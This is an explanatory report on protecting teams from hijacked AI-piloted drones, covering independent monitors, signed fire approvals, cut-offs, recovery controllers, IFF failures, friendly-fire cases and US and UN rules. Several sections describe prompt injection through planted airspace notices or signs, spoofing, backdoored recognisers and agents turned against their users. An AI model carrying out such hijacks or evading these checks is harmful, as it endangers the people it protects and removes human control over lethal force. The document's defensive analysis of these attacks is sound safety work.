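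Suppose the monitor must keep the drone outside a boundary around the team. It has to act early, because the drone needs room to stop. If the drone approaches at speed *v*, the monitor takes time *t* to react and the drone can slow down at a rate *a*, the distance needed is

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 20 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking of 5 metres a second every second, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A hijacker who controls the AI pilot can still direct most of the drone's movement, but if they fly it straight at the team at that speed, it will stop at the boundary before reaching them.

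The calculation assumes that the monitor has the drone's true position. In the earlier example of a slow spoofing attack, false satellite signals made the drone's estimated position wrong by 300 metres after ten minutes. If that error made the drone seem farther from the team than it was, the monitor would start braking when the drone was already 250 metres inside the boundary. With a wider margin, the attacker would only have to wait longer for the error to grow.

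A geofence on the weapon fails in the same way. Both guards also fail if the AI pilot calculates the position and passes it on, since the component they are meant to check would then control their input. The monitor needs its own source of position data. The navigator could carry a radio beacon that lets the drone measure its distance from the navigator, and the monitor could treat a lost signal as a sign that the team is close. An enemy who jammed the beacon might then ground the drone, and the team would lose the use of it, but the jamming wouldn't turn the drone against them.

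### Guards on the weapon

The weapon release can require proof that a person has approved each shot. In a strict version, the operator carries a small device with its own secret key and screen, separate from the ground computer. The device shows each target the drone proposes. If the operator presses a button to approve the target, the device signs a message that names it, permits one missile and expires after, say, twenty seconds. The weapon release rejects any firing command without such a message. A hijacker who controlled both the AI pilot and the ground computer could not forge an approval or reuse an old one.

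This removes the authority to fire from every part except the device and the weapon release. It also helps with the time condition, since an operator who is deceived once loses control of one missile rather than all four.

But the signature proves only that the operator pressed the button. An operator deceived by a false label may sign a valid approval for a shot at the navigator. The device's own screen is of limited use if the hijacker controls the computer that supplies its picture, because the operator may see the ridge while approving a shot at the truck.

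A second approval would help if it came from someone with different information. The navigator knows where the truck is because they drove it there. If the operator and the navigator would each independently approve a hijacker's target by mistake one time in ten, both would approve it one time in a hundred. But if both look at the same false video, the chance stays close to one in ten.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are the oldest well-known safeguard of this kind. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, starting with those kept in allied European countries, where it feared that someone might seize or use one without permission. The lock sits inside the weapon, which can't be armed without a code. The soldiers who guard the weapon do not normally have the code, and higher command sends it only with an order to use the weapon. On later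 versions, entering the wrong code a few times disables the weapon.

Separating possession of the weapon from the authority to use it is useful because someone who captured the weapon, its launcher and its whole crew would still lack the code. This is a reason to keep the drone's approval key off the aircraft and away from the ground computer, so that no single break-in gives an attacker both the missiles and the authority to fire them.

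The lock opens to any genuine code, whether or not the order is justified. In November 1979, a training exercise on a US air-defence computer appeared on warning screens as a real Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors, found no missiles and stood down. If they had believed the screens, the right people could have sent genuine codes for a false reason, and the locks would have opened. The other sensors were the protection in that case. A drone team asked to approve a shot is in a similar position but has far less time. Nuclear commanders expect never to use their codes, whereas a drone operator might approve several shots in an afternoon and come to press the button out of habit.

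Some designs rely on limits set beforehand instead of having a person approve each target. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026, in which a BAE Systems drone running software from the company Scaleout found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits and started it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. BAE's own account does not mention the strike. A drone that needs no radio link during the attack is very hard to jam, but the preset limits are then the only safeguard. If the drone had a false position or a hijacked recogniser, no person could refuse the strike.

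### Should anyone deploy such agents?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute turned two programming agents against their users. The institute concludes from the exploit that AI agents are not fit for national security or other safety-critical work. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It extends the advice to agents whose output goes unchecked into an automated process or informs safety-critical decisions. This advice would rule out the drone's AI pilot, which reads airspace notices and controls an aircraft. It might also rule out an agent that only summarised the notices for the operator, since the summaries could inform safety-critical decisions.

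The institute does not accept human oversight as a remedy either. It discourages the use of even the more restricted agents where people have to approve actions under time pressure. The Arizona and Air Force experiments lend some support to its doubts, but neither tested the situation the institute has in mind, in which someone has to approve the same kind of request again and again.

People who would deploy agents within hard limits agree with much of the diagnosis. Trail of Bits considers everything a language model produces inherently untrusted, and first asks whether a customer needs a group of agents at all. In its article, it thanks Boyan Milanov, one of the two researchers behind the institute's exploit, for his comments. But it argues that because the model is weak, the controls should sit outside it, and it calls designs such as CaMeL the most promising defence. The institute had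 already argued that organisations which reduce an agent's independence will struggle to resolve the problem fully. That is probably true, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it is only a partial solution.

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends largely on what it is allowed to output. Suppose an agent reads weather reports and can return only "fly" or "wait". Even a hijacker with complete control could only send the drone into a storm or keep it on the ground, so the team can work out the worst case beforehand and decide whether to accept it. For a target recogniser, the worst permitted output is a friendly vehicle labelled as an enemy, and no separation or fixed plan prevents that. The institute's advice is persuasive for the recogniser but seems too broad for the weather agent.

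The Pentagon has chosen to limit its use of AI rather than avoid it, at least in writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, test it about as strictly as human-written code and record which models they used. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety. The institute's objection to human oversight is weaker here than in combat, because a reviewer can spend a day reviewing and testing a change. It still applies if the AI produces more changes than the reviewers can read carefully.

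A supplier can also refuse certain uses. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about permitted uses, not hijacking, but its outcome affects which models a drone could carry.

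### US rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current public version took effect on 25 January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as the most recent in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). No updated text is publicly known, so it is unclear whether the 2023 requirements have changed.

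That version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) summarises the duties of people who authorise or operate such weapons: they must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive's clause on interference by unauthorised parties also covers hijacking.

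The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive also covers weapons that need no further intervention once activated, which contradicts the official's statement if "in the loop" has its usual meaning. The official may have meant that a person activates the weapon and answers for its use. The difference matters for the drone team because a person who only activates the drone can't refuse a target chosen by a hijacker.

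Congress has added some oversight. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, which also covers legal reviews for approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. A waiver can exempt a weapon from a review that might have found a weakness that hijackers could exploit.

In 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary two questions closely related to hijacking. According to a statement from his office, he asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. He also asked whether the department had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to foreign bases and airspace. The second question implies that an enemy might arrange an attack on friendly forces for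 its political effect, which would make even a single hijacked drone valuable to the enemy.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. This would help with hijacking, because someone who takes over a targeting program on a ground server may never touch a weapon, and safeguards that apply only to the weapon could miss the hijacked program.

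### The international text of September 2026

States have negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a report. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

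Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report describes what counts as such a weapon and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies. It calls for enough control and human judgement to comply with that law. It also covers responsibility and accountability, and sets out measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

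An earlier draft was more specific, with a paragraph prohibiting these weapons where users could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed that paragraph and also supported requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A weapon that an outsider can steer would have trouble complying with that prohibition, since its effects depend on what the outsider wants. This is an inference from the draft, which the ICRC discussed in terms of indiscriminate attacks.

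The draft is an unreliable guide to the final wording. The document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows a revised version dated 3 September, one day before the final session. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Reuters reports that the United States wanted flexibility in the text, including on human judgement, and that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

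States also disagree about what they accepted. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of human control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could use an autonomous drone that nobody can stop after launch and still comply, provided it judged the use lawful.

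In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to draft an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the month before the conference, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution supporting negotiations on one. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible.

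## Stopping a hijacked machine and protecting the people near it

If a drone is hijacked despite precautions, the team has to stop it before it harms anyone, or get out of its way. Before a mission, the team can work out how many seconds it would have to react and which preparations would give it more time.

### A time budget

Suppose a hijacker turns the drone towards the navigator from 600 metres away, at 30 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 20 seconds. If the detector takes 6 seconds to raise an alarm, the operator takes 8 to decide what to do and the cut-off takes 2 to work, 4 seconds remain before the drone would arrive. If detection takes 12 seconds, the cut-off works after 22 seconds, which is 2 seconds too late. These times are invented for illustration.

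For a drone at distance *D* flying at speed *v*, the time left is

*D* / *v* − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃),

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the times needed to detect the hijack, decide and cut off the drone. The table starts from the case with slow detection and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Seconds gained | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| Cut-off works in 1 second instead of 2 | 1 | −1 |
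| Alarm sounds after 6 seconds instead of 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Alarm triggers the cut-off, with no decision needed | 8 | 6 |
| Drone starts 1,200 metres away instead of 600 | 20 | 18 |

Keeping the drone farther away adds the most time, about 3.3 seconds for every extra 100 metres. Halving its speed adds as much time as doubling its distance, so a safety monitor that enforces a low speed near the team would also help. But a drone that protects the team can't always stay a kilometre away, and distance does little against missiles. If the hijacker controls the weapon release, the time to respond ends when the drone fires.

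The next largest gain comes from deciding in advance. Before the mission, the team agrees which alarms will trigger a response without anyone's consent. Most alarms are false when hijacks are rare, so the response has to be one the team can repeat without serious harm, such as disarming the missiles. The operator can then use the 8 seconds to decide whether to bring the aircraft down.

The navigator doesn't have to wait for that decision. If the same alarm is their signal to take cover, they have 8 seconds even with slow detection. At 3 metres a second, that is enough to reach a wall 24 metres away, and a false alarm means only a short run.

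The 4 seconds in the first case are not all spare, because a drone keeps moving after its motors stop. A drone flying level at a height of 50 metres takes about 3.2 seconds to fall and travels 96 metres forward in that time, ignoring air resistance. If its motors stop with 4 seconds left, when it is 120 metres from the navigator, it lands 24 metres short. From a height of 100 metres, it would land about 15 metres past the navigator, where other people might be standing.

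### Why a stop order may fail

The obvious response, sending a stop order over the command link, may not stop a hijacked drone. A hijacker who has captured the link may be blocking the operator's messages, and one who controls the flight computer can ignore the order. If the hijacker is in the ground computer, the order may never be sent, and the screen may still show that the drone has stopped.

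A stop order is more likely to work when the hijacker got in another way, such as through false satellite signals or a planted airspace notice. Even then, the order should go to a part of the aircraft other than the AI pilot, because the model could treat it as more text to weigh against the rest.

An independent cut-off bypasses the hijacked parts. It has its own receiver and secret key, and it controls a switch that the flight computer can't override. Separate switches for the weapons and the motors are better than one for both, since the team can nearly always cut power to the weapon release safely, even when dropping a heavy aircraft would be dangerous. An enemy who stole the handset could bring down a drone that hasn't been hijacked. It would be easier to make the drone behave suspiciously so that its own team brings it down. A strong enough jammer can also block the cut-off's radio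 signal.

Jamming can't keep a hijacked drone armed if its permission to fire expires unless the operator renews it. The weapon release works only for a short time after it receives each signed permission. The drone in the earlier examples can fire once every 30 seconds, so after the last renewal it can fire at most one missile if each permission lasts 10 seconds, or two if each lasts 45 seconds.

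Short permissions let an enemy disarm the drone by jamming the link for 10 seconds, perhaps just before attacking the team. Expiry also protects nobody while the renewals continue. If the ground computer sends them automatically, a hijacker who has broken into that computer can send them too. If the operator has to press a button every few seconds, they will soon do it out of habit.

A machine can stop firing when its permission to fire lapses, but an aircraft in the air still has to do something when its permission to fly lapses. Designers therefore choose a fallback state, which is what the machine does when control is lost, such as landing, hovering or returning home. None of these is safe in every situation, since landing may hand the drone to the enemy and hovering lasts only as long as the battery. When Iran captured the RQ-170, it claimed to have exploited the drone's use of satellite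 navigation to return home.

An enemy can usually trigger any of these fallbacks by jamming the link, so the drone should disable its missiles before it goes anywhere. If it then lands in the wrong field, the team loses the drone but is in much less danger from it.

### Drones that work without a link

Cut-offs and renewals both need a working radio, but armed forces want drones that can operate without one. In the Swedish test of January 2026, a drone chose and struck an armoured vehicle, but the connection stayed up throughout, so the test did not show what happens when nobody can call the drone back.

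A drone without a link is hard to jam, but TechRadar points out that it is riskier if it malfunctions or chooses the wrong target while cut off. False satellite signals, misleading signs and backdoors can still affect it.

An onboard timer can still end a drone's authority when the drone has no link. The timer must not rely on satellite signals for the time, because a spoofer can falsify them. The limit also has to be short to protect anyone nearby, since a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes. Commanders may reasonably accept a drone they can't recall for a long flight over enemy territory, but above their own people, losing the drone to jamming is usually less harmful than being unable to recall it.

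### Automatic recovery

Stopping a drone is not always necessary. If the only problem is a sensor giving false readings, the drone may be able to ignore that sensor and fly to safety by itself.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with two controllers. The normal one flies the mission, and a recovery controller takes over when a detector finds an attack. The recovery controller replaces the suspect sensor readings with "virtual sensors", which are predictions from a physical model of the drone. It then abandons the mission and steers to a region that the planners marked as safe.

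In their example, false satellite signals make the drone descend, as they did at White Sands. The detector registers that the reported height doesn't fit the commands the drone has been following, and the recovery controller uses predicted heights to bring the drone back up.

The safe region can be written as

*T* = {*x* : *θ*₂ ≤ *θ*₁ᵀ*x* ≤ *θ*₃},

where *x* lists the drone's position, speed and other quantities. The vector *θ*₁ picks out the one that matters, and *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are its limits. If *θ*₁ picks out height and the limits are 40 and 60 metres, the drone has recovered once it is between those heights.

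The researchers compared two versions of their method with two older ones. One version assumes that every sensor is compromised and relies entirely on predictions. The other discards only the sensor under attack and uses the rest. As the researchers increased the noise, both versions brought the drone back to the safe region more often than the older methods did, and closer to its centre. The version that used the uncompromised sensors did slightly better than the one that relied only on predictions.

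The remaining sensors help because predictions get worse with time. If a drone calculates its position from its measured acceleration, and that measurement has a constant error *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*bt*². With an error of 0.05 m/s², the drone is 2.5 metres off after ten seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. A drone flying on predictions alone therefore needs a safe place nearby.

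Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that recovery fails if nobody has loaded safe regions beforehand, or if a region turns out not to be safe. They propose having a language model choose a safe region from the camera image during the flight. In their illustration, the model has to pick a landing place among four buildings, two of them crowded with people. They plan to keep the model below 0.2 billion parameters so it can run quickly on board, and to have a separate program check its choices. They leave realistic tests to future work.

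Signs like those in the *CHAI* tests could mislead a model that chooses landing places from camera images. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues expect such attacks and propose splitting the model's input into parts, getting an answer from each and taking a majority vote, so that a planted instruction in one part can't decide the result alone. This would help less against a sign that affects most of the parts.

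Recovery also can't start until the detector raises an alarm, which a slow attack may never trigger. Recovery doesn't help against a captured command link, because the sensor readings are then accurate. And an enemy who can set off the detector on purpose can make the drone abandon its mission and fly to a place that may be easy to predict.

### A defending agent on board

Recovery deals with false readings but leaves an intruder in the drone's computers. In 2016, a NATO research group began designing software to find and remove intruders. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019) sets out the group's case.

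They assumed that enemy software would get into at least one computer on a vehicle or drone. Normally, sensors would report to a central office where specialists look for intruders and remove them remotely. In battle, the enemy may be jamming the link to that office, or the force may be keeping radio silence. Any soldiers on the vehicle are unlikely to have the skill or the time to do the specialists' work. An agent on board would therefore have to watch the computers, identify the intruder and destroy it, mostly without human help.

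The group expected enemy software to search for the agent, so the agent would have to hide. It also accepted that the agent might "break" the computer it was defending or delete important data, and argued that commanders would have to weigh that damage against the deaths the intruder could cause. The design lets the agent take destructive action only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. A remote controller could observe and direct the agent whenever the communications link allowed.

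Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, envisioned such agents on battlefields around 2035 to 2050 and wrote that they were beyond the AI available when he was writing. AISI's 2026 tests show that part of this judgement is out of date, but those tests involved breaking into networks, which is a different task from defending a vehicle in battle. Kott also noted that an agent on a vehicle has to run on a small, low-power processor without relying on a distant computer.

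The main objection is that a hijacker could take over the defending agent too, and would then control a trusted program that hides itself, deletes other software and acts without approval. The hijacker could exploit the agent's need to learn during battle, when Kott expected some of the examples it learned from to be deliberate deceptions. The objection is realistic because Milanov and Khlaaf turned security-checking agents against their own users.

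A hijacker might bring down the drone without controlling the defensive agent, by making the flight software look infected so that the agent deletes it. An agent that can only raise an alarm and disconnect the weapon release would be safer, but an intruder could then remain in the other computers.

### How a hijacked drone passes as a friend

If the team can't stop the drone, other friendly forces might shoot it down. But they first have to realise that it is dangerous, and the usual system for telling friends from enemies will wrongly identify it as friendly.

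Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange. A friendly ground station sends a query, and a device on the aircraft called a transponder replies with codes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* explains. A correct reply is evidence that the aircraft carries friendly equipment with valid codes, but it doesn't show who is controlling the aircraft. A hijacked drone still has its transponder, so it keeps identifying itself as friendly while it flies towards the people it was protecting.

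The force therefore needs a way to revoke the drone's friendly status. If all its aircraft share one secret key, it can exclude the drone only by giving every other aircraft a new key. Giving each aircraft its own identity lets the force send air-defence crews a list of identities they should no longer trust, but crews who don't receive the list will keep treating the drone as a friend.

Revoking a drone's friendly status doesn't show that it is an enemy, because IFF can only confirm friends. An aircraft that fails to reply may just have a broken transponder. A false report of a hijack could lead a crew to shoot down a drone that was never hijacked, or something flying near it, so the order to revoke needs at least as much protection as the order to fire.

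### The opposite error

Air-defence crews have shot down their own side's aircraft several times with no known hijacker involved. A team that becomes too ready to treat a friend as a threat could make the same mistake.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British parliament that the battery, following its rules for self-defence, had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system contributed to the accident.

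FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power but seemed to its crew to be working normally. The Patriot battery was operating alone, without its usual communications. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's eight contributory factors, which also include crew training, the rules of engagement and the routes aircraft were told to fly.

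Later in the same war, a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crew shot it down, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 2 of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The two losses came among 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. Most of the aircraft that flew past the batteries were friendly, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

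The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the main military IFF mode had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had repeatedly shown the same problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but that war involved some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

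Hawley blames the operators less than decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Crews practised routines rather than judgement, and learned from the Patriot culture to react quickly and trust the system. A drone team that drills its responses only for speed could make the same mistake with its own aircraft.

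The equipment that sends the query can fail too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared on operators' screens as unknown aircraft, and that the operators, who had just come on shift, didn't know about the malfunction.

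Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, writes that the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, and that commanders saw the danger too late to prevent the loss. But according to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. A team needs someone who is ready to object to a shot, and a few seconds to act on the objection.

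The largest recent loss is also the least explained. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on the night of 1 March, US time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement gives no cause, and no later official finding is publicly known. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September, Congressional Research Service data still listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

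Unnamed sources have since blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to activity in the air, but officials had not confirmed them. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared within days of the incident and leaned towards blaming a Patriot battery. It sensibly asked whether the F-15s had failed to answer the IFF query or the Kuwaitis had failed to recognise the answer. The link to AI in its title has little support, and if the reports about the fighter are right, a pilot fired the missiles.

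### After the drone has stopped

A hijack may continue after the drone is on the ground, because the hijacker may have copied its keys or may still be in the ground computer. The team should cancel every credential the drone held, including its command-link keys, IFF codes and network logins. It should then create new ones on a computer the hijacker could not have reached, because a hijacker who is still in the ground computer would get any new keys made there.

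Cutting a computer's power erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. Investigators need that evidence, so if the missiles are disarmed and the aircraft can't move, it is better to disconnect the computer from every network and copy its memory before switching it off.

The team should decide what evidence to keep based on how the hijacker might have got in. For a prompt injection, the team needs everything the AI pilot read before it changed course. For false satellite signals, it needs the raw readings from the receiver and the other sensors. For a backdoor, it needs the model and the images that came before the attack. A hijacker can alter records on the drone, so the team should also keep records the drone never controlled, such as a ground radar's track or a video from someone's phone.

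Without such records, a team may never learn whether it faced a hijacker or a fault. Major armed forces investigated the 2003 incidents, but the Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Until the team knows the cause, it should assume that every drone with the same software has the same weakness, as Scharre argued about weapons of one type. Grounding them all deprives the team of their use, and an enemy might hijack one drone just to make the team ground the other nineteen. As the team learns more, it can ground fewer drones. A key stolen from one drone affects that drone, a planted notice affects every drone that reads it, and a backdoor affects every copy of the model, including copies in other units.

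A drone should return to service only when investigators know how the hijacker got in and have closed that route. The team can check the repair by having a colleague repeat the attack on an unarmed aircraft, since normal flights would prove little. If nobody can find the cause, the drone might return with less authority, for example as an unarmed lookout that stays away from people. Neither the commander who urgently needs the drone nor the company that sold it should approve its return.

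The next crew also has to know what is still wrong. *Gettysburg*'s operators went on watch unaware of a fault in the system they relied on, and they might have learned of it from a written list of known faults at each handover.

Armed forces sometimes keep using a weapon before it is fully repaired. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to remain the main American defence against missiles and aircraft for years, so it wanted the system kept in use but with more control by its operators. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, records that operational tests of a Patriot upgrade with better identification of aircraft and a newer IFF mode did not begin until September 2016, more than thirteen years after the Tornado was lost.

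### Emergencies beyond one team

One team can ground its own drones, but it can't warn everyone else who uses the same model. A flaw might affect several armed forces, as well as companies whose robots or vehicles run related software. Somebody needs the authority to alert them all and a way to reach them quickly.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle AI emergencies. It considers scenarios in which an AI escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or a public model helps someone make biological weapons. None of these involves a hijacked drone, but the theft is closely related because someone with a copy of a model can practise attacks on it in private.

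In 2024, researchers pointed out that AI was missing from the government's National Preparedness Report. They recommended written plans for particular emergencies, with agreed triggers for activating them, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI threat. They also proposed a permanent emergency unit to coordinate the departments, each of which would know its responsibilities in advance, and channels for countries to warn each other quickly. The government had not adopted these proposals at the time.

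For hijacked machines, a useful trigger for grounding a type of drone might be two unexplained attacks by that type on its own side within a week. The plan would specify which official can ground the type everywhere and what replaces the drones in the meantime. A false alarm would disarm many units at once, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one. The official would need a way to confirm the reports before acting, but other teams would remain exposed while that happened.

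Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular drills so that the government can correct its plans before a real emergency. A drill would show whether a warning reaches every unit and how long it takes, but it would help only if somebody then fixed the faults. Exercises exposed the weakness in Patriot's IFF for years without anyone fixing it.
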